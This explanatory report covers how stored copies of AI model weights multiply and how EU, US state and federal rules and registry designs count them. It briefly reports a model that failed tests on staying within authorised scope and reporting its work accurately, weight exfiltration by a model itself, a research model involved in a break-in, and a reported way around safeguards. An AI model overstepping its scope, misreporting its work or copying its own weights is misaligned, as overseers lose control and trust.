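# Tracking inactive, archived and unlisted copies of AI models

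## Stored model copies and why they are hard to count

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively small amount of code that calculates with them. Training sets the weights over weeks or months, and afterwards they are stored like any other data. Anyone who has the weights and the matching code can run the model. Some laws call weights "parameters", as do engineers when they count them, so a model with one trillion parameters has one trillion weights.

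A developer holds many more sets of weights than it offers to customers. Its storage contains saves made during training, retired models, models it decided not to release, backups of all of these, and some files that nobody remembers making. To keep track of them, the developer needs a registry that records which copies exist, where they are and who is responsible for each. Here, a copy means one stored instance of a set of weights, in any format, at one location. The same weights stored in data centres in Virginia and Ireland count as two copies.

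Stored model copies are harder to count than goods in a warehouse for two reasons. First, copying a model's weights leaves the original file unchanged, so a theft leaves nothing missing. Any trace would be elsewhere, in access logs, network traffic or the disk that received the new copy. Second, a stored copy can do neither harm nor good until its holder finds the hardware and runs it. Until then, it answers no requests and draws almost no power, so outsiders have very little to observe.

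Running a copy of a model costs far less than training it did. In a report on protecting weights from theft, the US research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It compared these with an estimate of less than $0.005 per thousand tokens (word fragments) for running a model, or under $5 per million. Newer models have made these figures out of date, but the large gap remains. Someone who holds a copy avoids the training cost and needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the layout of the network), which RAND thinks a thief might infer from the weights.

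Several groups want a count of copies, for purposes that partly conflict. Security teams want few copies, each with a named person responsible, because every extra copy could be stolen. RAND knew of at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Regulators want to know which models a company answers for. A court may want a copy kept as evidence, or proof that a company destroyed one. A verifier, an outside party such as an auditor or a treaty inspector who checks the holder's claims, wants assurance that the holder has declared every copy. Some users and researchers want old models preserved and worry that no copies will remain. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* restates the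 company's commitment to preserve model weights.

When a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, nobody can count the copies, and RAND sees no value in securing particular ones.

### How one training project produces many copies

Large training runs use thousands of chips at once, and some of those chips fail. The training software saves the state of the run at regular intervals, and engineers can restart from the last of these saves, called checkpoints. The latest checkpoint is enough to recover from a chip failure, but some problems go unnoticed for days. If engineers discover that a batch of bad data entered the run a week ago, they need a checkpoint from before that point. Researchers also want old checkpoints so they can study when in training a given ability appeared.

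This first stage, in which the model learns to predict text, produces a base model. In post-training, the developer turns the base model into a product by training it further on examples of good answers and by applying reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever scored well. Each round changes the weights and so produces a derivative, which is a different set of weights made from an existing one. Merging, which averages two or more sets of weights, also produces derivatives. Teams usually try several recipes and release one of the resulting models, and the rejected candidates stay on disk until somebody deletes them.

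Safety staff may train a derivative that does not refuse requests, to test what the model could do for a determined criminal. This derivative is a separate set of weights, and a thief would probably prefer it to the released model. Other safeguards, such as a filter that screens requests and replies, sit outside the weights. Switching off the filter makes the service less restrained but creates no new copy. An auditor who hears of "the version without safeguards" therefore has to ask whether it is a separate model in the registry or the same model with a filter switched off.

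Developers then place replicas of the finished model near their users, often in more than one number format, and servers that load the model may leave a cached copy on their local disks. Cloud partners make the copies harder to count. InfoQ's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Astra for Coding and Computer Use* (2026) lists Microsoft Azure and Amazon's AWS Bedrock among the channels for OpenAI's flagship model but does not report where the weights are stored. Microsoft and Amazon may hold copies in their own data centres, or their services may pass requests to machines that OpenAI controls, and a customer would see no difference between the two.

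It is also unclear whether outside evaluators hold copies of a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released at launch, has sections on external evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, a private testing organisation. Evaluators can do a lot of testing by sending questions and reading answers over a remote connection, without ever holding a file. RAND observes that most uses of weights do not require flexible read access to the whole set, so a developer can place a copy-resistant interface between the weights and the people using them. An auditor can use a list of partners to decide where to ask about copies, but any of those partners may not have one.

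Many copies are made automatically. Backup software copies files every night, and storage systems take snapshots, records of a disk at one moment, which can retain a file after its owner deletes it. Engineers also copy checkpoints into personal folders while debugging and may leave them there when they change teams. Counting files does not give the number of copies, because training software splits a large checkpoint into hundreds or thousands of files, so a folder with a thousand files may hold only one copy, or an incomplete one.

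### How much space the copies take

RAND put the weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time, in the terabyte range. For example, a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up one terabyte (TB). A petabyte (PB) is a thousand terabytes.

| What the developer saves | Bytes per parameter | One copy | 200 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at 4 bits | 0.5 | 0.5 TB | 0.1 PB |
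| Weights at 16 bits | 2 | 2 TB | 0.4 PB |
| Resumable checkpoint | 14 | 14 TB | 2.8 PB |

Finished weights are commonly stored at 16 bits each. Rounding them to 4 bits lowers the model's quality somewhat and reduces its size to slightly more than a quarter of the original, because the format also stores scaling factors.

The 14 bytes need explaining. To resume training exactly where it stopped, the software needs more than the weights. In a common arrangement it calculates with a 16-bit working set of weights, at 2 bytes each, but it also maintains a 32-bit master set, at 4 bytes each, because a single training step often changes a weight by so little that rounding to 16 bits would erase the change. The optimizer, the procedure that decides how far to move each weight, maintains two running averages for every parameter. One tracks the recent gradient, which is the slope of the error as the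 weight changes; the optimizer moves the weight down that slope, against the gradient, to reduce the error. The other tracks the square of the gradient, a measure of how steep the slope has been. At 32 bits each, the averages add 4 bytes and another 4:

2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes per parameter.

Checkpoint size depends on what the developer stores. A developer can leave out the working set, which is only a rounded version of the master, and store only 12 bytes per parameter. Some optimizers also reduce the total by storing their averages at lower precision. Stripping an old checkpoint down to its 16-bit weights shrinks it from 14 TB to 2 TB. The model runs as well as before, but nobody can resume the original training exactly from that copy.

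Suppose a developer saves 200 resumable checkpoints and backs up each at a second site, which makes 400 copies totaling 5.6 PB. It exports the last checkpoint as a plain 16-bit base model and backs that up too, adding 2 copies and 4 TB. Post-training produces 20 candidates, and the safety team makes 2 versions that do not refuse requests. These are all stored at 16 bits with backups, adding 44 copies and 88 TB. The developer releases one candidate and places it at five sites in both 16-bit and 4-bit form, adding 10 copies and 12.5 TB.

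The public knows only one product name, but there are 456 copies in total, occupying about 5.7 PB. They contain 222 different sets of weights, if the exported base and the last checkpoint count as one set, and likewise the 4-bit and 16-bit forms.

The riskiest copies take up little of the storage. In this example, checkpoints fill 98 percent of the space, and the remaining 2 percent holds the base model, the candidates, the versions that do not refuse and the copies serving customers. Someone checking the storage bill might notice that a whole archive of checkpoints is missing from the registry, but would be unlikely to notice one extra 4-bit copy of the finished model, which takes up about one part in 11,000 of the space.

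This qualifies RAND's assumption that the size of frontier models makes unauthorised duplication easier to monitor or prevent. The assumption is reasonable at the boundary of a network, where a monitoring system can detect two terabytes leaving, but there is little time to respond. Over a link of 10 gigabits per second, the transfer takes about 27 minutes, and the 4-bit version takes under 7. Inside the network, where checkpoints of 14 TB routinely move around, size alone does little to make an unauthorised copy stand out.

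### Running, kept, listed

People describe model copies as "retired", "shelved", "archived" or "secret", and each of these words blends answers to separate questions about whether a copy is running, whether someone is keeping it on purpose, and whether it is listed. A copy is inactive if it is not loaded on chips to answer requests. An inactive copy is archived if its holder deliberately keeps it for possible later use. A copy is unlisted if it is missing from the registry or declaration that should include it. The literature on verifying AI agreements calls unlisted copies "undeclared".

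A developer may keep a model after cancelling its release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not do so, after the model fell short in internal tests on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users accurately what work it had done. Headlines said that OpenAI had "scrapped" the release, but the company expects to use the model's base for further rounds of reinforcement learning and for new models in the GPT-6 series, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), a Russian-language summary of Wall Street Journal reporting.

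That claim is second-hand, and Cyprus Mail quotes OpenAI on the release but not on the base. The Russian word in the summary, *основа*, is also ambiguous. It could mean the base model before post-training, or GPT-6.1 as a starting point for more work. These would be different files, and a registry would need to record which one OpenAI kept. In November Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported the launch of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, but not whether OpenAI had built it from the 6.1 base.

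At least one set of weights from the project is reportedly being kept on purpose, but it is less clear whether any copy is running. InfoCity adds that OpenAI plans in-depth studies of what caused the model's faults. Studying a model's behaviour generally means loading it and giving it tasks, so a shelved model may still be in use. GPT-6.1 is absent from OpenAI's range of products, and public reports do not show whether an internal registry includes it.

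A model labelled "retired" may still be in use. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but still offers it to all paying users of its website and to developers on request. "Unreleased" models may be in use too. OpenAI's staff were using GPT-6 Astra weeks before its public launch. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release played a main part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, according to *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, a Bulgarian news report from Стандарт. A registry compiled from the product catalogue would not have included that model.

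The three questions have eight possible combinations of answers, and each can occur. The examples below are hypothetical except for Claude Opus 3, and we only assume that it has a registry entry.

| Running? | Kept on purpose? | On the list? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Claude Opus 3, retired but still serving users |
| Yes | Yes | No | A research model in daily internal use that nobody registered because it has no product name |
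| Yes | No | Yes | A registered test copy still loaded on a server after the evaluation ended |
| Yes | No | No | A copy that an engineer loaded for a debugging session and forgot |
| No | Yes | Yes | The base of a shelved model, held for further training under its own entry |
| No | Yes | No | A copy that a team set aside for convenience, or that a company hides |
| No | No | Yes | An old checkpoint past its deletion date but still on disk |
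| No | No | No | A file that survives in a snapshot after its owner deleted it |

Which rows matter depends on who is using the table. A treaty inspector worries most about an inactive copy that somebody deliberately keeps and leaves off the list, since a cheater would want a hidden archive. A security team may worry more about the forgotten file in the last row, because nobody watches it and it is as useful to a thief as the official archive of the same weights. If a court has ordered a company to destroy the model, that forgotten file means the company has not complied, even if everyone there believes it has.

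An inactive copy can also be easier to protect than a running one, and harder for others to find. A model that serves customers has to stay reachable online, which RAND identifies as a constraint on how far a developer can isolate it. The holder of an inactive copy can put it on a disk with no network connection and lock the disk in a cabinet, where remote thieves can't reach it and inspectors searching the company's systems over the network won't find it.

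## Which stored copies the rules cover

Most AI rules take effect when a company releases a model or puts it to use, so they often don't cover a copy that is only stored. The most explicit exception is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text of July 2025 on how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives companies that sign the code the objective of "accountability over all copies of stored model parameters", across all devices and locations.

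### The EU Code's registry

Appendix 4.2 of the Code pairs this objective with a measure, a secure internal registry of all devices and locations that hold parameters. The measure only requires a list of places, although the objective concerns copies. The developer with 456 copies at up to seven sites could list its storage systems and satisfy the wording of the measure without knowing how many copies each system holds. The list would be the same if one of those systems also held a stray copy of the finished model.

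An auditor should therefore judge the registry against the objective. The Code supports that reading because it lets a signatory replace the registry only if the replacement achieves the same objective and the signatory justifies the change to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator.

Other measures in the same appendix limit which copies may exist. Signatories commit to encrypting parameters in storage and in transit, and to decrypting them only for legitimate use and only into non-persistent memory. A decrypted copy left on a server's local disk breaks this commitment even if the registry lists the server. Signatories also commit to alerts when somebody copies parameters to a device the company does not manage. They may phase in protections as a model's capabilities grow, so an early checkpoint may get weaker protection than the finished model.

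The commitments apply only to companies that sign, and the safety chapter concerns only providers of models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 28 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Article 55 of the Act still requires companies that have not signed to give models with systemic risk adequate cybersecurity protection, but it does not mention a registry of copies.

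The heading of Appendix 4.2 limits it to "unreleased" parameters. The word is best read as describing the weights rather than the product, so a model that customers use over the internet can still have unreleased parameters. Samwald and colleagues describe a product launch as placing a model on the market, and the security commitment ends only when the parameters become available for download or the developer securely deletes them. On this reading, the registry covers serving copies, backups and rejected candidates, but not weights that the developer has published.

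It is less clear whether the rules cover a research model that never goes on sale. Signatories commit to protecting their models along the whole lifecycle, including development before launch, so the registry should cover a model intended for the market from early on. But the AI Act's duties apply to providers who place a model on the EU market. A company could argue that the Act does not cover a model that was never meant for customers, such as the OpenAI internal research model involved in the Hugging Face break-in. Samwald and colleagues, however, say that signatories are to take into account the models they are developing or using as well as those they sell, and to read the commitments in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk. A signatory that leaves internal models off its registry would therefore be relying on a narrow reading of commitments that are meant to be read broadly.

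### How a copy leaves the Code's protection

The security duty lasts until the developer publishes the parameters or securely deletes them. It continues after a product is withdrawn because the commitment is meant to prevent theft and unauthorised release, and a retired model's archive is still worth stealing. Deletion ends the duty only if it reaches every copy, so any file that survives in a snapshot is still covered, even if nobody knows about it.

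The security commitment exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one available for free. But the best downloadable model keeps improving, so an archived model can become exempt even though it hasn't changed.

A model can become exempt soon after its release. Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* reports two findings by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. In May 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, about eight months behind the frontier. In July it judged another such model, GLM-5.2, comparable overall to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released about six months earlier. Opus 4.6 would not necessarily have become exempt that month, because the exemption requires a model to be inferior, not just comparable.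 Still, if the gap stays that small, many archived models could lose the Code's protection within about a year of release. Claude Opus 3, released in 2024, has very probably lost it already.

The exemption does not specify how to compare two models. A model that is weaker overall may still be better at finding software vulnerabilities, which might be the only ability that matters to a criminal. Elsewhere in the Code, a developer that wants to treat a model as no riskier than an older one must compare benchmark scores for each systemic risk separately, but the exemption has no such test. The security commitment does not require developers to announce when they start relying on the exemption. It is also unclear whether an early checkpoint counts as a separate model, which might be exempt from the start, or as one stage of a stronger model.

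The exemption mostly makes sense for a security team. It is less helpful to a court that wants proof of deletion or a treaty inspector who wants every copy declared, because both need to account for a model even if a better one is free to download. A company that stops tracking its exempt models would have no records to show them.

The registry is internal. The AI Office instead receives a Model Report, in which the developer describes its security measures and the versions on the market or in use. The developer does not have to include other versions, such as a rejected candidate in storage. Signatories also keep track of their risk-reduction measures so they can provide evidence of them on request.

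Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and other information, evaluate a model, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw one. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for an incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request. The Code remains voluntary, but a company that cites its registry as evidence of compliance now has reason to expect the Commission to ask to see it. Providers of models that went on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, which delays the Act's effect on older archives.

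### Duties to keep documents

A duty to keep documents about a model does not require keeping the model itself. Signatories to the Code must keep descriptions of a model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures for at least ten years after it goes on the market. ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes a similar ten-year period in the separate transparency chapter for documents on licensing, training data, computing and energy use. Signatories must keep records of serious incidents for at least five years.

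None of these provisions requires the developer to keep weights. It could securely delete every copy on the day it withdraws a model and still fully comply, as long as it keeps the paperwork. Eight years later, a regulator could read the evaluation results but could not rerun the tests. A developer can also keep the weights indefinitely after the retention period for the documents has ended. An order to delete a model, by contrast, applies to the weights themselves.

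Under the Code, signatories must send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. Such breaches include exfiltration of the model's weights, even by the model itself. Because a theft leaves the original file in place, the company may not notice it, so the five days may start late or never. A registry combined with access logs gives the company a better chance of noticing.

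### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's presumption, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer.

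That provision covers stored weights whether or not anyone runs them. The public receives a description of security practices, but the law does not require the developer to count its copies or reveal where they are. A company could therefore publish a sound framework without a complete registry.

SB 53 has separate requirements for internal use. A developer must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, and must send summaries of its assessments of that risk to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. The law therefore covers a model that staff use every day, even before customers have access to it. A shelved model that nobody runs has no internal use to assess, so only the security provision covers it. A developer must publish a transparency report on a new model only when it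 deploys the model, meaning it makes the model available to third parties for purposes other than development or evaluation. A model that never leaves the company therefore doesn't need a report.

Under California's SB 53, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so stealing a copy and merely storing it would not trigger a report on that ground. Under the EU Code, the exfiltration may be reportable in itself.

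New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After the legislature passed it in June 2025, the governor and lawmakers agreed on amendments that brought it close to the California text, so it has much the same effect on stored copies. Large developers also have to register with the state, but their entries do not show how many models they keep or where.

### Federal reporting and export controls

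For about fifteen months, the US federal government asked who held model weights. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require companies developing the most powerful models to report who owned and possessed the weights and what physical and digital measures protected them. The interim threshold was 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

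Possession is a useful concept for inactive copies because a company still possesses an archive it has not opened for a year. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report who possessed their model weights but not how many copies existed, so a company could have answered by naming itself and its cloud provider. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, proposed a rule that would have required regular reports. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had issued a final rule.

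The bureau had meanwhile tried to control the weights directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*, an interim final rule of January 2025, added entry 4E091 to the list of controlled goods to cover the weights of certain advanced models. Companies would have needed authorisation to send these weights abroad or transfer them within a foreign country. A related provision extended the control to some weights produced outside the United States.

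This control would have covered inactive copies, since a backup sent to a foreign data centre is an export even if nobody loads it. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a trade lawyers' summary, adds that companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could have used a licence exception, and that the most advanced US weights could have been stored abroad only under strict security conditions. The bureau exempted models with downloadable weights and closed models less powerful than the best downloadable ones, much as the EU Code does. To comply, an exporter would have had to know which of its copies were abroad, but would not have needed an inventory of copies at home.

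The rule never had any practical effect. Two days before companies had to begin complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditors, the GAO, confirmed that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, unenforced, in May 2026. On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the 2025 rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), noting that it had never enforced it. The rescission removes both entry 4E091 and the provision on weights produced abroad, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

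The replacement regulates chips and access to them. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know it provides computing above a threshold to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of computing power. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, rates about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

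Running a single stolen model takes far fewer chips. A one-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up about 0.5 TB, which fits in the 0.64 TB of combined memory on eight H100s. The new rule may make it harder to train a rival model or serve a large public, but someone who already has a copy could rent enough chips to run it and stay well below the threshold, so restricting computing is a poor substitute for knowing where the copies are.

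### The Fable 5 letter

The government used export controls on two of Anthropic's models after the announcement that the 2025 rule would not be enforced, but before the rule formally ended. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent the company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one firm without a general rule. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere, even one of its own employees.

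The department did not publish the letter, and accounts of its legal basis differ. According to Mondaq, the letter reportedly invoked the Export Control Reform Act, the main US export control statute, and existing controls on military-intelligence end uses. Digital Applied (2026) cites a section on emerging technologies in the same statute, but it is a marketing agency's blog and therefore weak evidence for the specific provision. The letter did not rely on an active control over model weights, since the bureau was not enforcing entry 4E091.

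The licence requirement could cover both files and access. Sending the weights to a foreign data centre would be an export of the model in the ordinary sense. Letting a foreign national use the model over the internet transfers no weights, but Mayer Brown describes the government's action as extending controls to the provision of access as well. This departed from the bureau's earlier advice. According to WilmerHale, the bureau had said that its rules did not apply to remote computing services, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user.

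The circumstances suggest that access was the main concern. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that, according to Anthropic, officials were worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks. Such a bypass is a problem with a running model, so moving an archive to another country would not solve it. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers. None of the published accounts describes an order to list, relocate or delete stored copies.

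A copy already stored in Ireland would probably have needed no licence to stay there, because storage alone is neither an export nor a transfer. A licence might have been needed before a foreign engineer could open it. Inside the United States, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, which export lawyers call a deemed export. To comply, Anthropic would have had to know where each copy was and who could open it.

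The department made an exception for certain trusted partners on 26 June and lifted the licence requirement four days later. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter of 30 June as ending the need for a licence for exports, in-country transfers and deemed exports. The control therefore no longer applied to the models, wherever Anthropic kept their weights. But the government had shown it could impose such a requirement on one company overnight, and a company without a current record of its copies and their users would struggle to comply that fast.

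### Lists of models, systems and services

Several researchers want governments to keep their own list of AI models. Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly argued for one in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023). Elliot McKernon and colleagues proposed a design in *AI Model Registries* (2024). Developers would report a model's architecture, its size, and the computing power and data used to train it.

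These facts describe a model, so they are the same for every copy of its weights and need no update when somebody makes a backup. Under this scheme, the developer with 456 copies might file a single entry for its released product, or a few more if the law also covered unreleased candidates. The government would learn that the model existed and who was responsible for it. The entry would still be accurate if the developer kept a hidden archive of the same weights.

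If a government required developers to report the location of every copy, its list would be out of date within a day unless developers connected their storage systems to it, because the set of copies changes whenever backup software runs or a serving site is added. A thief who obtained the list would also know where to look. It would be more practical for developers to report models to the government, keep the list of copies themselves, and open that list to inspection. The EU's approach is close to this, but its Model Reports cover models on their way to market, and the exemption can take an archive outside the Code.

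Existing public lists record services and systems rather than copies of models. China's internet regulator publishes a list of the generative AI services that companies have registered with it. The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A system is the product built around a model, and several systems may use the same set of weights. Once the Act's high-risk duties apply, providers will have to state whether each system is on the market, out of service or recalled, so the database can include retired systems. Most of the database will be public, but entries for policing, migration and border control will go into a restricted section.

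Banks have kept inventories of their mathematical models for longer. In 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7, US bank regulators asked banks to keep information on models in use, under development and recently retired. These models are mostly formulas for estimating things like credit losses, and the inventory goes to managers, auditors and bank examiners. Its coverage is a good precedent because it includes models before and after they are used. But "retired" here means that the bank no longer relies on the model. Like the status field in the EU database, it does not establish whether the files still exist.

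| Rule or proposal | Object counted | Treatment of inactive copies | Who sees the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Appendix 4.2 (voluntary) | Devices and locations, with all copies as the objective | Covered until publication or secure deletion, unless a better model is downloadable | The developer; the Commission on request |
| EU Code, Model Report | Models and the versions on the market or in use | No required entry for versions merely in storage | The AI Office |
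| California SB 53 | Nothing; the developer describes its practices | Covered by the security provision for unreleased weights | The public sees the framework; a state office gets summaries on internal use |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers | Similar to California | State officials; the public sees the framework |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | Owners and possessors of weights | Covered, with no count of copies | Federal government |
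| Export control entry 4E091 (rescinded November 2026, never enforced) | Exports and foreign transfers of weights | Covered when a copy crossed a border or changed hands abroad | Export control officials |
| Fable 5 letter (12 to 30 June 2026) | Transfers of two model families and access to them | Storage alone probably needed no licence | Anthropic and the Commerce Department |
| Proposed national registries | Models | One entry however many copies exist | Government |
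| US bank inventories (2011 guidance) | Models in use, in development or recently retired | Retired models listed, files not tracked | The bank and its examiners |
| EU high-risk database | AI systems | Retired systems listed by status, weights not tracked | Mostly the public |

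## Deciding what counts as one entry in a registry

Existing rules and proposals count different things, including devices, models and companies, so two honest lists of one developer's holdings can have very different totals. Kovrr's *What Counts as One AI Asset?* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, gives the example of two teams that inventory the same organisation and count 41 and 112 assets because nobody has decided what a row represents. Someone setting up a registry of stored models can make each entry a model family, a distinct set of weights, a copy or a storage location.

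### One project counted four ways

Suppose a developer saves 200 checkpoints in one training run, makes 12 post-trained variants from the last checkpoint, and stores one copy of everything at each of three sites. A registry would have 1 entry for the project if it counted families, 212 if it counted sets of weights, 636 if it counted copies, and 3 if it counted locations. The table shows how some ordinary events would change these totals, taking each event separately.

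| Event | Families | Sets of weights | Copies | Locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 1 | 212 | 636 | 3 |
| An engineer copies the released variant to a laptop | 1 | 212 | 637 | 4 |
| Somebody makes a second copy of that variant at the backup site | 1 | 212 | 637 | 3 |
| The safety team trains a version that does not refuse requests and saves it at one site | 1 | 213 | 637 | 3 |
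| The developer deletes one variant at two of the three sites | 1 | 212 | 634 | 3 |
| The developer deletes every checkpoint except the last, at all sites | 1 | 13 | 39 | 3 |

The family count never changes. It suits assigning legal responsibility, and the European Commission (2025) uses something close to it in its guidelines on the AI Act. Techniques such as merging and quantisation (storing weights at lower precision) make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. The Commission therefore treats everything a provider develops from the start of a large pre-training run onwards as the same model, so all 212 sets of weights would count as one.

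The guidelines also suggest that an early checkpoint would not be exempt from the EU Code's security commitment just because it is weak on its own. If stages of development are not separate models, a company should judge the checkpoint together with the finished model. But the guidelines interpret the Act rather than the Code, and they are not legally binding.

McKernon and colleagues, who proposed a national registry, also group models into families, mainly to reduce paperwork for developers. They note that GPT-3 comprised eight models when OpenAI published it and at least 50 by 2024. Their registry would hold full details only for the most capable version on each measure, such as size or training compute. This would give a regulator a manageable list, but a security team could not use it to locate copies of a model.

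Guards and inspectors can use a list of locations to decide where to go, but in the example it would reveal only the laptop. A count of distinct weights would reveal the version that does not refuse, but not the laptop or the incomplete deletion. The number of copies changes in all three cases, but the new total is 637 each time, so it doesn't show which event occurred.

The best arrangement is one entry for each distinct set of weights, with a line under it for each copy. The example would need 212 entries and 636 lines. A developer can sort those lines to count families or locations, but couldn't identify the 636 copies from a single entry for the family.

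### Identifying a copy by its hash

File names don't reliably show whether two copies hold the same weights. *Lagged Coupling* (2026), a study of how models develop during training, includes a check that every checkpoint in a training run has different contents. The check failed on a widely copied version of Pythia-2.8B, a public research model, because files labelled as different checkpoints held identical weights. A separate community report found the affected files identical across early training steps, from 0 to 6,300. A registry based on the labels would have listed the same weights several times.

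The check relied on hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing a single bit of the file produces an unrelated hash. Two different files could have the same SHA-256 hash, but the chance of any accidental match among a billion files is about 4 in 10^60, and nobody has publicly produced a matching pair on purpose.

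A stored model usually consists of many files, so identifying it takes several steps:

1. Compute the hash of each file.
2. List each file's path and hash in a fixed order. This list is called a manifest.
3. Hash the manifest. The result is a single identifier for the whole set of files.
4. Sign the manifest with a private key, so that anyone with the matching public key can check who issued it and whether it has changed.

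If H is the hash function, and the files have paths p₁ to pₙ and contents f₁ to fₙ, then

identifier = H( p₁, H(f₁); p₂, H(f₂); … ; pₙ, H(fₙ) ).

A change to any file changes its hash, which changes the manifest and therefore the identifier. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for signing such a manifest. It covers the weights and related files, such as the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces a model reads. The signature sits in a separate file, so a developer can sign an old archive without altering it. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that a manifest includes file paths, so renaming a file can change the identifier. Developers should write paths relative to the model's own folder so that moving the folder does not change the identifier.

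A valid signature doesn't guarantee that the files match their label. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest supplier can validly sign a tampered model. A signature also doesn't guarantee that a record lists every file. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a prototype that signs a record of each model it trains and can later download every listed file and recompute its hash. This would expose an altered file, but the prototype would not examine a file missing from the record.

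Two copies with the same identifier contain the same files and therefore the same weights, but copies with different identifiers may also have the same weights. Any change to the weights changes the identifier, as *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) notes, but so does splitting the same weights into a different number of files. Liu and Tsai converted one model with two versions of the same program and got identical weights but different descriptive data, which changes the hash of the whole file.

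A second hash, taken over the weights alone, deals with this problem. Software stores weights in named blocks called tensors, so the developer can hash each complete tensor, list the results by name, and hash the list. The registry should include both hashes, because the first detects any alteration and the second shows whether differently packaged copies contain the same weights.

Both hashes fail when a model is converted to lower precision. Liu and Tsai compressed the same 16-bit file on an Apple computer and a Linux machine, using the same release of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally. In three of the four compressed formats they tried, the two machines produced different weights. The compiler on the Apple machine had merged multiplications and additions into single operations, which round once instead of twice, and this occasionally changed the scale that the program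 chose for a block of weights. When Liu and Tsai turned the merging off, all four formats matched. In the format they tested for quality, the versions with and without merging performed equally well, within measurement error. An auditor who finds two 4-bit files with different hashes therefore cannot conclude that they come from different models or that somebody tampered with one.

An auditor can test whether a compressed file came from a particular parent by repeating the compression, but only with good records. Liu and Tsai tried this on eight files from four public repositories. They reproduced one using only the published descriptions and the files supplied with them. They reproduced seven, on one type of processor, after adding the precision used for each tensor and the right compiler setting. They also needed the publisher's calibration file, which holds statistics on the importance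 of different weights. When they recomputed these statistics for one model from the same text, the values differed slightly, which changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors.

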